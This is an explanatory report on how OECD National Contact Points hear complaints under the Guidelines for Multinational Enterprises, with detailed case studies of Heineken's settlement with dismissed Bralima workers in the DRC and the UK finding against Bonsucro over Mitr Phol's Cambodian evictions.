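# OECD National Contact Points as a complaint mechanism for corporate soft law, and whether frontier AI commitments could have one

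## The OECD Guidelines and how a complaint moves through a National Contact Point

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct (the Guidelines) are joint recommendations from governments to companies that work across borders. They cover disclosure, human rights, employment, the environment, bribery, consumer protection, technology, competition and tax. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its members and some non-members, 52 countries in all, have accepted the Guidelines. The Guidelines are soft law, because no court enforces them as such. But each of these 52 governments must run a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints that a company has not followed them.

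The arrangement matters for AI governance because frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have also made largely voluntary safety commitments. Whether a similar office could hear complaints about those commitments depends in large part on what the existing offices can and cannot do.

### Voluntary for the company, binding on the government

The OECD (2023) describes companies' observance of the Guidelines as "voluntary and not legally enforceable". But under a Decision of the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, governments "shall set up" NCPs. Council Decisions bind every member that did not abstain when they were adopted, according to the OECD's overview of its legal instruments.

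This split goes back to a drafting problem in the 1970s. The OECD's founding convention allowed it to take decisions, make recommendations and enter into agreements, but only towards states and international organisations, not companies. Theo Vogelaar, who chaired the drafting group, avoided this limit by using a declaration, a form the convention does not list. Governments would address companies on their own behalf and then entrust the follow-up to the OECD. Van 't Foort (2017), in *The History of National Contact Points and the OECD Guidelines*, calls the eventual result a "unique combination of soft-law guidelines with a legally binding implementation mechanism".

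The binding obligations are limited. A government must have an NCP and provide it with staff and money, though it may take its own "internal budget capacity and practices" into account. Procedures attached to the Decision govern how complaints are handled, but they create no additional rights or obligations under international law. In the Procedures, "will" marks an expectation, "should" a recommendation and "may" only guidance. It is also unclear whether a complainant can hold a government to its duty to have and resource an NCP. Van Eyk, whom van 't Foort cites, argues that adhering states owe this duty to one another and that their inhabitants cannot invoke it.

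Governments adopted the Guidelines on 21 June 1976. Developing countries were then pressing for a binding UN code for transnational corporations, according to *Fifty years of the OECD Guidelines* (2026), by the OECD's Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC). Contact points appeared in 1979 without binding status, and the Council made them compulsory in 1984. Few people used the system in the 1990s. A revision in 2000 created the present complaint procedure. Another in 2011 added a chapter on human rights and a general expectation of due diligence, the process by which a company identifies, prevents, reduces and accounts for harm linked to its business. The latest update, in June 2023, extended due diligence to the development, sale and use of technology and made peer review of NCPs compulsory. The OECD followed with due diligence guidance for AI in 2026.

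The Guidelines are voluntary, but they have sometimes had consequences for companies, even before any NCP existed. In January 1977, the Belgian subsidiary of the American firm Badger went bankrupt and about 250 employees lost their jobs. The parent company refused to pay what the subsidiary owed them, and under the law of the time it was probably not liable. The trade unions went both to an Antwerp court and to the OECD's Investment Committee, which oversees the Guidelines. Badger settled, agreeing to pay up to 120 million Belgian francs. Because there was also a lawsuit, the settlement can't be credited to the Guidelines alone, but van 't Foort treats the case as the first successful use of them. Two years later, a Dutch court ruled against the tobacco company BATCO for breaking off talks with a union over a factory closure. The ruling rested mainly on Dutch law, but the judges also gave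 some weight to a public statement by the parent company's chairman endorsing the Guidelines.

### Which companies the Guidelines reach

Governments address the Guidelines to enterprises "operating in or from their territories". This covers what a foreign company does inside an adhering country and what a company headquartered in an adhering country does anywhere in the world. For example, the Norwegian NCP took a complaint about how the telecoms company Telenor left Myanmar, which does not adhere to the Guidelines. Complainants have no NCP to turn to only when the headquarters and the harm are both outside the adhering countries. Of the 56 complaints that NCPs closed in 2025, a quarter concerned a company from an adhering country and events in a non-adhering one, according to the OECD's annual report, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). Another 9% concerned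 a company from a non-adhering country and events in an adhering one.

The drafters deliberately left "multinational enterprise" without a precise definition. The main criteria are whether an entity's structure or activities are international and whether its form, purpose or activities are commercial. Ownership may be private, public or mixed, and the recommendations apply to every entity in a group, whether parent or subsidiary. Some NCPs have stretched the term further by accepting complaints against export credit agencies and non-governmental organisations (Accountability Console, *A guide to National Contact Points (NCPs) for the OECD Guidelines*).

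### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

Governments' expectations of a company depend on how closely it is involved in a harm. A company causes a harm when its own activities produce it. OECD Watch's *National Contact Point complaints*, a filing guide from the network that represents civil society at the OECD, gives the example of an employer who discriminates against women in hiring. A company that causes a harm should stop it and remedy it.

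A company contributes to harm when its activity causes, facilitates or incentivises another party to do the harm, and the contribution must be substantial. For example, if a retailer sets a delivery date that it knows from earlier orders is unworkable, and the factory forces its workers into excessive overtime to meet it, the factory causes the harm and the retailer contributes to it. The retailer should stop contributing, help remedy the harm and use its leverage over the factory to reduce any remaining harm.

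A company that neither causes nor contributes to a harm may still be directly linked to it through a business relationship connected to its operations, products or services. For example, an electronics maker might buy cobalt from a trader who mines it with child labour. Governments expect the maker to use its leverage on the trader, but not to provide the remedy itself. A complainant who wants compensation therefore has good reason to argue that the company contributed to the harm, and OECD Watch advises complainants to argue for the closest relationship the facts support. It also says that a company that is only linked to a harm can become a contributor if it knows of the harm and does nothing effective about it for long enough.

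A company's "business relationships" include its suppliers, subcontractors, clients and the companies it invests in, as well as organisations that license, buy or use its products. The term generally excludes individual consumers, although a company can still contribute to harm they cause. Due diligence on a product should cover its intended use and any misuse the company could reasonably foresee. Before 2011, a complaint about a business partner usually needed an investment connection between the two firms. According to OECD Watch figures reported by van 't Foort, this requirement accounted for roughly 64% of rejections in the decade after 2000.

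### The five steps of a complaint

Any person, group or organisation with an interest in the matter can file a complaint, which OECD documents call a "specific instance". Filing is free and open to complainants from any country. Complainants must identify themselves to the NCP but can ask it to withhold their names from the company. Under OECD Watch's interpretation, developed in consultation with the OECD secretariat, an NCP judges conduct before 8 June 2023 by the 2011 text of the Guidelines.

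If the complaint touches more than one adhering country, the NCPs concerned first have two months to coordinate and choose a lead. The NCP of the country where the problem arose would generally lead, but practice has moved away from that rule. In 15 complaints closed in 2025, the company was headquartered in one adhering country and the problem arose in another. The NCP of the headquarters country led in two thirds of them, which the OECD attributes partly to a wish to change company policy at the top. If the NCPs cannot agree, the one that received the complaint decides. They do not have to publish anything at this stage, but they should keep the parties informed. The choice matters to both sides because the lead NCP's rules then govern the whole procedure.

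The lead NCP next makes an initial assessment, for which it has three months. It decides whether the complaint merits further examination, taking into account:

- who the complainant is and what interest it has in the matter;
- whether the issue is relevant to the Guidelines and rests on sufficient and credible information;
- whether the Guidelines cover the company;
- whether there seems to be a link between the company's activities and the issue;
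- how far the law or other proceedings limit what the NCP can contribute;
- whether examining the issue would serve the purposes and effectiveness of the Guidelines.

The bar for accepting a complaint is low by design. OECD Watch interprets the evidence test as requiring a claim to be plausible, not proven, and acceptance does not imply fault. The UK NCP's *Initial assessment* (2025) of a trade union complaint against a bank opens with this caution. A pending lawsuit does not automatically bar a complaint. The NCP should consider whether its help could still do some good without seriously prejudicing a party or putting anyone in contempt of court, but according to OECD Watch, many NCPs have dismissed such complaints automatically. An NCP that rejects a complaint must publish a statement with its reasons, though it may omit a party's name where naming it would be unfair. Publishing a decision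 to accept a complaint is optional.

After accepting a complaint, the NCP offers its good offices, meaning help in reaching an agreement, usually through mediation. The parties decide whether to take up the offer. NCP staff may mediate themselves or bring in an outside mediator, and they should explain the relevant standards so that the parties do not agree to something that conflicts with the Guidelines. What each side reveals in the talks stays confidential, even after they end, unless that side agrees otherwise or the information is already public. The complaint's existence is normally not confidential. This step has no fixed time limit. The NCP agrees a reasonable period with the parties, and OECD Watch tells complainants that it is nominally about six months.

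The NCP should issue a final statement within three months of the end of the procedure. Both parties may comment on a draft, but the NCP decides the final text. If the parties have reached an agreement, the statement records this and includes only the content that both allow. If they have not, or if the company did not take part, the statement sets out the issues, each side's position, the NCP's reasons for accepting the complaint and how far the parties engaged.

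A final statement can also contain recommendations, a finding, or both. Recommendations are the NCP's advice on what the company should do from now on. NCPs should make them where relevant when talks fail, and can make them even after the parties have settled. A finding, called a "determination" in OECD documents, is the NCP's published conclusion on whether the company followed the Guidelines. Findings are optional, and an NCP may issue one only if national law and its own rules allow it. From 2023 through 2025, only seven NCPs issued findings in complaints they closed.

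Governments have long disagreed about findings. The Finnish NCP issued the first in 1980, when it doubted that Philips had consulted its Finnish staff properly before closing a plant. OECD Watch wants all NCPs to issue them, arguing that they make the standards clearer, give complainants public acknowledgement and push companies to negotiate seriously. However, a company may speak less freely in talks run by an office that could later judge it. Using an outside mediator probably reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

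In the last stage, follow-up, the NCP checks whether the company has carried out the agreement or the recommendations. It sets the timetable in consultation with the parties and should publish what it learns. Follow-up commonly takes place one year after the final statement, which the UK NCP (2020) gives as its usual interval. The procedure up to the final statement should take 12 months, or 14 where NCPs first have to coordinate, but on average it takes far longer.

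### What an NCP cannot do

An NCP has almost none of a court's powers. The UK NCP says it has "no formal investigatory powers" and cannot compel a business to act or to implement its findings. An NCP cannot order a company to hand over documents or attend a meeting, and it cannot impose fines or award damages. A company pays money only if it agrees to. It may also refuse to take part, or leave during mediation, usually without any formal consequence.

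If a company refuses to take part, the NCP can continue without it and publish the outcome. It may examine the issues using the information it has, make recommendations and, where its rules permit, issue a finding against the absent company. It may also tell other parts of government whether the company engaged in good faith. The OECD reports that about 17% of NCPs also inform the officials who decide on export credits, trade advocacy and similar support about companies' involvement in complaints. This could hurt a company that depends on such support, but publicity is the main pressure on companies that don't.

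The parties cannot appeal the substance of a case to the OECD, because the Council Decision bars the Investment Committee from reaching conclusions about individual companies. An adhering government, OECD Watch or the official business and union committees can ask the Committee whether an NCP handled a complaint properly, and can ask it to clarify what the Guidelines mean. Complainants cannot make these requests themselves. Some countries offer a domestic review, as the UK does for rejected complaints and final statements.

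### How governments organise their NCPs

Governments can build the office more or less as they like. The OECD sorts the 52 NCPs into five forms:

| Form | Who makes up the NCP | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agency | One official, or several from the same service, in one ministry | 20 |
| Inter-agency | Representatives of several ministries or agencies | 11 |
| Multipartite | Government officials together with stakeholder representatives, such as business and unions | 14 |
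| Expert-based | Experts whom the government appoints from outside its own ranks | 4 |
| Hybrid | A mix of the other forms | 3 |

An NCP's independence depends on more than its formal structure. According to the UK NCP's *About us* page, the British NCP began in 2000 as a small unit in the department responsible for investment policy. A complainant might reasonably wonder how hard such a unit will press an investor. A steering board with members from business, trade unions, non-governmental organisations and other departments oversees the NCP's work, which partly addresses this concern. Across the network, 36 NCPs have at least one advisory body.

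In return for this freedom, governments have agreed that every NCP should be equally effective, whatever its form. The OECD calls this functional equivalence and measures it by seven criteria: an NCP should be visible, accessible, transparent, accountable, impartial and equitable, predictable, and compatible with the Guidelines. Visibility requires a proper website, and accessibility rules out a filing fee. Predictability requires the NCP to publish its rules for handling complaints, with time limits, and to warn the parties of delays. Impartiality covers conflicts of interest among the people who handle the complaint and imbalances of money and power between the parties.

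Governments face only mild pressure to meet these criteria. NCPs periodically review one another and recommend improvements; the compulsory round began in 2025 with eight countries. If an NCP has plainly failed to function for a long time without good reason, the Investment Committee can make recommendations to its government and ask it to report back, repeatedly if necessary. The Committee acts by consensus, and the government in question takes part in the decision. *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, a critique of the latest revision, argues that the new procedures suggest good measures for strengthening NCPs but largely do not require specific ones. In 2025, 25 years after the complaint procedure began, three of the 52 NCPs still had no rules of their own for handling complaints.

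## Heineken in the Democratic Republic of the Congo: a complaint that ended in payment

In 2017 Heineken, the Dutch brewer, agreed to pay compensation to former workers at a brewery in Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), who had complained to the Dutch NCP. The brewery belonged to Bralima, a Congolese company in which Heineken had held about 95% of the shares since 1987. Such payments are very rare. Of the ten complaints the Dutch NCP closed between 2012 and 2018, only this one brought the complainants money, according to *NCP 2012-2018*, an evaluation by van 't Foort, Argyrou and colleagues for the Dutch foreign ministry.

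### The dismissals in Bukavu

Bralima dismissed the workers between 1999 and 2003, during the Congolese civil war, when the rebel movement RCD-Goma effectively controlled the area. The complaint concerned 168 people, and the Dutch National Contact Point's *Final Statement Former employees of Bralima vs. Bralima and Heineken* (2017) summarises their allegations. Some said the company had forced them into early retirement in 2000 without notice or reasons, which drastically cut their state pensions. Others said Bralima had called them to a meeting at short notice and handed them an "amicable" separation agreement that it had already signed. They said they could either sign on the spot for less than the legal minimum or leave with nothing.

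Bralima also dismissed workers en masse in 2000. Congolese law required a competent authority to approve this, but the workers said Bralima had gone to RCD-Goma for approval instead and then replaced them with temporary staff. The dismissed workers wanted €200 million from Bralima and Heineken, about €1.2 million per worker.

The companies denied wrongdoing and said they had found no sign of cooperation with RCD-Goma. They said the war had reduced Bralima's revenues so much that it had to cut jobs to keep operating. They also said that everyone who left had received at least the legal minimum and that nobody had made deliberate errors in the calculations. This did not rule out accidental errors, which may have made it easier to settle later.

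### Why the Dutch office took the case

The workers had no NCP at home because the DRC does not adhere to the Guidelines, so they went to the one in Heineken's home country. Three former employees filed the complaint on 14 December 2015, and 148 of the workers signed a mandate for them.

By then the dismissals were 12 to 16 years old. A few NCPs accept only events from the previous year, according to OECD Watch's *Six secrets to success*, and would have rejected the complaint for that reason. The Dutch NCP has no time limit, but it takes old complaints only from people who have tried for many years to get attention for the issue, as van ’t Foort and colleagues explain. It also considers whether they have repeatedly sought redress without getting access to it. John Namegabe Bugabo, one of the three representatives, said that the workers had sought remedy "for many years", in a statement quoted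 in *Historic agreement between Heineken and former Congolese workers seeking remedy* by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that advised them. The NCP did not describe these attempts in its final statement.

Because the case was old, the NCP also had to apply the 2000 edition of the Guidelines, which did not mention corporate groups but did ask companies to encourage their "business partners, including suppliers and sub-contractors" to act in line with the Guidelines. The NCP reasoned that a 95% subsidiary was a very strong kind of business partner, so the Guidelines covered Bralima as well as Heineken. This mattered because, according to Kwant's *Is HEINEKEN truly “Brewing a Better World”?*, Heineken had told the NCP that it saw no breach and had always regarded the dismissals as a matter for Bralima.

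The NCP came under early pressure to reject the complaint, as emerged at a 2017 UN forum in Geneva where Heineken, the NCP and the workers discussed the case. OECD Watch does not name the source of the pressure. The NCP was fairly well placed to resist because its four members are independent of the ministries, and a year before the complaint the government had ended the minister's right to add comments to the NCP's decisions before publication.

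The NCP accepted the complaint on 28 June 2016. It would not investigate the individual dismissals, and it told the parties that it could not decide on compensation. But it did not treat the demand for money as a reason to refuse the complaint. OECD Watch says some other NCPs would have refused it, on the view that the procedure deals only with future conduct.

### From Bukavu to Kampala and Paris

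The initial assessment took more than six months, twice the time allowed. Heineken caused part of the delay by proposing that the workers first meet Bralima's management. The two sides met in Bukavu in April 2016, without the NCP, and both reported learning nothing new.

Once the NCP had accepted the complaint, both sides asked for an outside mediator, and the NCP appointed one who knew the region well. In December 2016 the mediator travelled to Bukavu, visited the brewery and met Bralima officials and more than 60 former workers. Van ’t Foort and colleagues describe the mediator as partly a fact-finder, so the mediator did some of the investigation that the NCP had declined to do. According to the Dutch National Contact Point, because of this groundwork, no new information came up in the formal talks to damage trust between the parties.

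Those talks took place in late January 2017 at the Dutch embassy in Kampala, Uganda, because the parties wanted neutral ground outside the DRC. They produced a plan for the next steps, and payment came later. Heineken hired an expert in Congolese labour law, whom the NCP and the workers' representatives approved. In March the expert and Heineken met about 150 former workers in Bukavu, and the expert then spent three months reviewing the surviving information. On 30 June the two sides met again at the Dutch embassy in Paris. The representatives held an assembly of the workers three days later, and Heineken returned to Bukavu in July to meet about 140 of them. The NCP published its final statement on 18 August 2017, 20 months after the complaint arrived.

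The Dutch state paid for much of what made these meetings possible. According to OECD Watch, the NCP helped pay to bring three of the workers to Kampala, which they could not have afforded themselves. It also had key documents translated between French and English. The costs were small by government standards. The NCP's total travel spending in 2017 was about €12,600, up from €6,100 the year before, and van 't Foort and colleagues attribute most of it to mediation meetings abroad.

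### What Heineken paid

The parties kept the terms confidential. In its final statement, the NCP reported only that the parties had reached "a satisfactory outcome", and it made no finding on whether Bralima had underpaid anyone or dealt with the rebels. *After Fourteen Years the OECD NCP of The Netherlands Serves Justice* (Erkens, 2018) points out that outsiders still cannot tell whose account is true.

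There is little doubt that Heineken agreed to pay. The Dutch government refers to an agreement on financial compensation for the 168 workers in its second national action plan on business and human rights, which the website Global NAPs excerpts. The amount is less certain:

- The Dutch newspaper NRC reported €1.1 million on the day of the settlement, according to OECD Watch.
- Erkens cites media reports of $1.3 million, which was about the same sum at the time, and notes that Heineken did not confirm any payment.
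- OECD Watch, which helped the workers file, gives about $2 million, with up to $45,000 for some workers and widows. It says that this came out at the Geneva forum, where Heineken was on the panel.

The payment would average about €6,500 per worker on the lowest figure and $12,000 on the highest. Either total is less than 1% of the €200 million the workers had demanded. A better comparison would be with what Congolese law entitled them to, but the parties did not publish the expert's review. The NCP did not monitor the arrangements between the three representatives and the workers they spoke for, so the public record does not show how the workers divided the money.

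Heineken also said it would write a policy on doing business in volatile and conflict-affected countries. The NCP recommended that companies keep employees in such places informed and monitor how their subsidiaries handle complaints from current and former staff. It planned to check on progress in summer 2018, but its follow-up statement did not appear until April 2021. The NCP then concluded that the parties had fully implemented the agreement, according to the OECD complaints database entry *Former employees of Bralima & Heineken and Bralima*.

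The secrecy drew criticism, including from the NCP, which wrote that it "regrets" being unable to share all the lessons of the case. Kwant argues that transparency should be the default and that the NCP gave no reason for departing from it. But the NCP had little choice once both parties wanted the terms kept secret, and Erkens notes that confidentiality is an important reason companies agree to take part. The secrecy disadvantages later complainants, who can't see what the workers won or how the parties calculated it.

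### Why this complaint led to a payment

Van 't Foort and colleagues call a company's willingness a critical factor in reaching any agreement, and Heineken did not seem willing at first. Dutch and French newspapers covered the case regularly while it was going on, and Heineken's representative said at the Geneva forum that media and public attention had helped convince management to engage.

OECD Watch points to a second incentive. The Dutch NCP tells companies at the outset that if they refuse to take part or mediation fails, it will investigate and publish a finding. A company found in breach loses access to Dutch export credit guarantees and other state support. This threat was probably weaker than OECD Watch suggests, and publicity is the better-documented explanation. The NCP did little fact-finding of its own in those years and had already ruled out examining the individual dismissals,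 so it would have struggled to support a finding about them.

The claim was also well suited to a payment. It concerned a known group of people, one brewery and a period of about four years, and Congolese law set a minimum that an expert could compare with what Bralima had paid. Many other complaints to the Dutch NCP did not centre on a sum of money. One concerned Shell's reporting of oil spills, and another the use in American executions of drugs made by Mylan. The natural remedy in such cases is a change of policy.

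But two later complaints about Bralima failed despite having identifiable victims and limited claims. Maurice Kajangu, another former employee, complained to the same NCP in October 2018 that the company had dismissed him unlawfully. The NCP rejected the complaint the following August because he had not sufficiently substantiated it, according to the OECD's *Maurice Kajangu & Bralima, Heineken N.V*. In November 2019 four more former workers alleged unlawful dismissal and withheld or miscalculated compensation. According to the OECD, the NCP rejected that complaint too, on the grounds that the Guidelines do not cover individual labour disputes and the case had no wider implications. The 168 workers had alleged mass dismissals with a rebel group's approval, which was much harder to treat as a private employment matter.

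Heineken's ownership of nearly all of Bralima, the company that had dismissed the Bukavu workers, probably helped as well. Another Dutch case concerned the pay of foreign construction workers employed by a subcontractor at a power plant. The energy company Nuon reached an agreement in that case, but it included no compensation for the complainants.

The Dutch NCP was neither rich nor well staffed. It spent an average of about €350,000 a year between 2014 and 2017, including salaries, which was less than the Norwegian and Danish NCPs spent, although it handled more complaints than either. It had three full-time staff, and its members, whom the government appointed for 26 hours a month, said they worked at least twice that. This case stood out because the NCP spent money so that the workers could take part in the talks and sent a mediator to the place where the events had happened. A good NCP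 isn't enough to produce a payment, since the Dutch one closed nine other complaints in the same period without any compensation.

The NGOs' contribution is the hardest to isolate. SOMO and Afrewatch, a Congolese organisation, advised the workers throughout, and OECD Watch reports that both the workers and the NCP considered this help key to the complaint's success. Both NGOs belong to OECD Watch, so it is partly judging its own side's work. Still, 168 people in Bukavu probably could not have carried a complaint through 20 months of procedure in Europe without such help.

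### A second group of workers

Heineken has since left the DRC. In November 2025 it sold the Bukavu brewery to a Mauritian company for €1, after losing operational control there as armed groups advanced, according to the news outlet Semafor. On 10 April 2026 it announced the sale of Bralima to another Mauritian company, ELNA Holdings, which will take full responsibility for operations and employees, according to Heineken (2026). Heineken keeps its brands and licenses them to Bralima.

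Four days after that announcement, 22 former workers filed a new complaint against Heineken with the Dutch NCP. They allege illegal dismissals and human rights violations, as well as corruption and tax problems connected to the €1 sale. OECD Watch lists the complaint as filed and has withheld its text because the workers fear for their safety.

The sale of Bralima should not bar the complaint, since the workers' employment predates Heineken's exit from Bukavu. But it could make a settlement like the one in 2017 harder to reach. That settlement followed a review of old company records and several meetings with Bralima's managers, and Heineken no longer controls the records or the managers.

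## Bonsucro: a complaint against the body that runs a voluntary standard

Bonsucro is a London non-profit that sets a sustainability standard for sugar cane. It owned no plantations and evicted nobody, whereas Heineken owned almost all of the company that dismissed the Bukavu workers. In January 2022 the UK NCP nevertheless found that Bonsucro had breached the Guidelines by readmitting the Thai sugar producer Mitr Phol without properly checking what the company had done for families who had lost their land in Cambodia. *In the Wake of Bonsucro* (Corcione, 2023) describes this as the first such finding against any organisation that runs or audits voluntary sustainability standards.

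Bonsucro is a multi-stakeholder initiative, a body through which companies, NGOs and sometimes governments pursue a common aim. Companies that pay a fee and promise to follow its code of conduct can associate themselves with its brand. To be certified, members must also pass an assessment by outside auditors. The complainants put its membership at over 500 companies in more than 40 countries.

### Mitr Phol leaves and returns

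In 2008 the Cambodian government granted 70-year land concessions to three companies connected to Mitr Phol. More than 700 families lost land and livelihoods to the resulting plantation, according to Inclusive Development International's *Displaced Cambodian families reach long-awaited settlement with Thai sugar giant*. In one village, police and private security forces bulldozed houses, burned fields and beat villagers. Hoy Mai, a community leader, walked more than 300 kilometres while pregnant to petition the prime minister, and later gave birth in prison.

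Mitr Phol joined Bonsucro in June 2010, according to the UK NCP's *Final statement*. In January 2011, the Cambodian human rights group LICADHO and another NGO complained to Bonsucro about the evictions. Mitr Phol left later that year without addressing the complaint. Bonsucro told the NGOs that the company would have to re-engage with the complaint before rejoining, but readmitted it in mid-2015 without reopening the case. In October 2015, Thailand's National Human Rights Commission found that Mitr Phol had failed to respect human rights and should compensate the families. The NGOs say Bonsucro gave the company a sustainability award two weeks after the commission published its report.

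The NGOs filed an amended complaint with Bonsucro in 2016. Bonsucro dismissed it in November 2018, on the grounds that Mitr Phol had not broken Bonsucro's internal rules while it was a member. On 11 March 2019, LICADHO, Equitable Cambodia and the American NGO Inclusive Development International (IDI) filed a complaint against Bonsucro with the UK NCP. Mitr Phol was a Thai company and the evictions had happened in Cambodia, so the NCP had no obvious basis for hearing a complaint against Mitr Phol itself, but it could hear one against Bonsucro.

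### Whether a membership body is an enterprise

Bonsucro objected that the UK NCP was the wrong forum for grievances about Mitr Phol and that the NGOs should not pursue those grievances through Bonsucro. The UK NCP replied that the Guidelines cover harm linked to a company through its business relationships. Responsibility for the evictions stayed with whoever had carried them out, and the complaint was about how Bonsucro had responded.

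The NCP also had to decide whether Bonsucro, a non-profit association, was a multinational enterprise. It held that the Guidelines applied to Bonsucro "as a company with member organisations established in more than one country". This reasoning is weak, because members are not subsidiaries and Bonsucro does not run their businesses.

The Swiss NCP had given a better reason in 2018, when it accepted a complaint against a similar body, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil. An Indonesian group alleged that the Roundtable had failed for six years to resolve a land dispute between villagers and one of its members. According to OECD Watch, the Swiss NCP decided that the Guidelines covered the Roundtable because it had commercial activities. The complaint ended in an agreed plan for a legal review of the dispute, so the Swiss NCP never ruled on the Roundtable's conduct. Bonsucro denied that its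 activities were comparable, but it charged for membership, which fits the Swiss test reasonably well.

Bonsucro also pointed out that the evictions predated the 2011 human rights chapter. The NCP agreed that it could not apply the chapter to earlier conduct. But the families were still without compensation in 2015, and the NCP could judge how Bonsucro dealt with that outstanding harm when it readmitted Mitr Phol. The NCP also did not treat a class action against Mitr Phol in Thailand as a reason to decline the complaint. It accepted the complaint on 25 September 2019, more than six months after receiving it.

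### Leverage over a member

Mediation by video and telephone began in January 2020 and had failed by May. The NCP then examined the complaint, relying on the parties' submissions, its own desk research and a conversation with the Foreign Office.

The NCP first had to connect Bonsucro to the evictions. Bonsucro argued that it dealt only with Mitr Phol, a Thai company, and not with the three firms that held the concessions. The NGOs answered that the directors of all three firms were or had been senior figures at Mitr Phol, and that the firms had applied for their concessions on the same day. The NCP accepted that the firms were connected to Mitr Phol. It then held that Mitr Phol's membership fee, which bought access to the Bonsucro brand's benefits, created a business relationship between Mitr Phol and Bonsucro. Bonsucro was therefore directly linked to the harm, which is the loosest of the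 three kinds of involvement that the Guidelines recognise.

A company in that position should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A company can have leverage without having control. For example, a buyer can take its orders elsewhere, and a membership body can refuse or withdraw membership. If a company has too little leverage, the Guidelines suggest ways to gain more, such as acting with other companies.

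The UK NCP accepted that Bonsucro had no leverage over the evictions when they happened, since Mitr Phol had not yet joined. But when Mitr Phol wanted to return in 2015, Bonsucro could have refused or required it to do something for the families first. The NGOs called this a "special leverage", because membership gives a company a good reputation that it can't easily get on its own.

Bonsucro said it had been satisfied in 2015 that Mitr Phol had used what leverage it had when the concessions went back to the Cambodian government, no longer had connections to the country, and had engaged an independent party to review what had happened there. Bonsucro gave the NCP no evidence for these claims and did not show how it had checked them. The NCP concluded that Bonsucro had not used its leverage appropriately. This finding relies heavily on the lack of evidence, so a body that could document its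 reasons might have defended the same decision more successfully.

### The checks that Bonsucro did not make

The second breach concerned due diligence. Bonsucro argued that its checks suited its size, since in 2011 it had an income of £680,000 and a staff of five. The NCP answered that most enterprises can do basic desk research. Very little research would have been enough here, because newspapers had covered the land concessions in February 2010 and Bonsucro had received a complaint about them in 2011.

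Bonsucro also argued that due diligence is about continuous improvement and that a body like itself cannot demand perfection before a company joins. This is reasonable, since a standard that admits only blameless companies won't improve the others. But the NCP was asking what minimum on human rights Bonsucro set for new members and what it had required of Mitr Phol before readmitting it. Bonsucro provided neither, and relied on members' promises and self-assessments without explaining how it verified them.

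### No breach on the grievance mechanism

The NCP was more lenient on the rest of the complaint. The NGOs had said Bonsucro lacked a proper human rights policy. The NCP assessed a code of conduct that Bonsucro adopted in April 2020, a year after the complaint, and found it adequate, but it did not assess the code in force in 2015.

The NGOs had also said that Bonsucro's own grievance mechanism was ineffective. The NCP found no breach because, under the provision it applied, companies should help remedy harm that they have caused or contributed to, and Bonsucro had done neither. As a result, nobody ruled on whether Bonsucro had handled the complaints of 2011 and 2016 properly, which was much of what the NGOs objected to. The NCP added that Bonsucro had since set up a better mechanism, although the NGOs thought that parts of it still fell short of the UN's criteria.

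Under OECD guidance, which the NCP quoted, multi-stakeholder initiatives should run a mechanism for complaints about the initiative itself, distinct from any mechanism for complaints about members. Bonsucro's critics needed both. Corcione suggests that an NCP could decide the question of remedy differently in another case. If a certifier's failure to use its leverage encouraged or facilitated the harm, the NCP could find that the certifier had contributed to the harm and should help remedy it.

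The NCP's only recommendation was that Bonsucro keep improving its processes to uphold "the highest levels of ongoing due diligence of its members". The NCP did not ask Bonsucro to suspend Mitr Phol or press it to pay.

Both sides asked for a procedural review of the statement, which the NCP had completed in June 2021. The review panel rejected both requests, though it noted missed deadlines and staff turnover at the NCP. Bonsucro had objected, among other things, that the NCP made findings about Mitr Phol, which was not a party. That objection could have undermined any complaint about a business relationship. According to the UK NCP, the panel answered that a business partner whose actions caused the alleged harm does not count as a "non-party" for this purpose. The final statement appeared on 11 January 2022, 34 months after the complaint.

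### From the finding to a settlement

For the next three years the families received nothing. The UK NCP's *Follow-up statement* says follow-up began in March 2023, when IDI reported that Mitr Phol had still not remedied the harm and that Bonsucro had not used its leverage to get it to do so. The NCP next contacted Bonsucro on 10 September 2024 to ask for more information. Bonsucro replied that it was keeping Mitr Phol's membership under review, had given the company research on ways to provide remedy, and had encouraged other members that traded with Mitr Phol to use their leverage. It also said that failing to cooperate in remedy could be grounds for withdrawing the company's membership.

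In January 2025 the NGOs and Bonsucro held talks outside the NCP procedure. On 18 February Mitr Phol and the families reached an agreement, according to the news site Prachatai English. In May Mitr Phol paid what IDI calls a substantial donation to support the community. The amount is not public.

The OECD's description of this as a case in which the parties reached agreement during follow-up is easy to misread. The agreement settled the Thai class action, which villagers had filed in 2018, a year before the NCP complaint. A Thai court led the mediation, and Mitr Phol, which paid, was never a party to the NCP case.

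### How much credit the NCP deserves

Inclusive Development International (IDI) has given two accounts of why Mitr Phol settled. When it announced the settlement, IDI credited the Thai litigation and the work with big brands that buy Mitr Phol's sugar (its customers include Nestlé, Mars and Coca-Cola), and did not mention Bonsucro or the NCP. After the follow-up statement in October 2025, IDI told OECD Watch that the NCP complaint had "played an important role". In this account, the finding led Bonsucro to change its rules, which allowed it to put Mitr Phol's membership under review. The follow-up then gave the NGOs a chance to ask what the review meant in practice and to push for more, at the same time as the court-ordered mediation and pressure from several buyers.

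The accounts are compatible, and the second focuses on the NCP because OECD Watch had asked about the NCP case. The dates suggest that the finding achieved little for the families until the NCP went back to Bonsucro and asked what it had done, but the court's mediation would explain the timing just as well. The lawsuit was probably necessary, since only a court could have ordered Mitr Phol to pay. The NCP most likely added some pressure at a useful moment, but there is no good way to measure how much.

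The NCP case more plausibly contributed to some of the changes at Bonsucro, though not all of them. Bonsucro says it was already revising its policies when the NCP took up the complaint, and the new code and grievance mechanism came before the finding. The due diligence process for members came nine months after the finding. Under that process, Bonsucro assesses the risks that applicants and members pose, and asks high-risk ones for an action plan with deadlines. IDI said that Bonsucro had also consulted it about another company's application, which IDI considered a positive change. The UK NCP was satisfied overall but noted that the process still set no minimum thresholds for members, much the same gap it had criticised in 2022.

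Many complaints never get this follow-up. According to the OECD, NCPs reported following up their recommendations in only six cases in 2025, although 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024 had included plans for follow-up.

### What other bodies can take from the case

The case supports a general rule that a body that vouches for its members' conduct can be held accountable for how it admits and keeps them. Even if it has caused no harm itself, it should check applicants' past conduct, set minimum standards for entry and use its power over membership when a member leaves serious harm unremedied.

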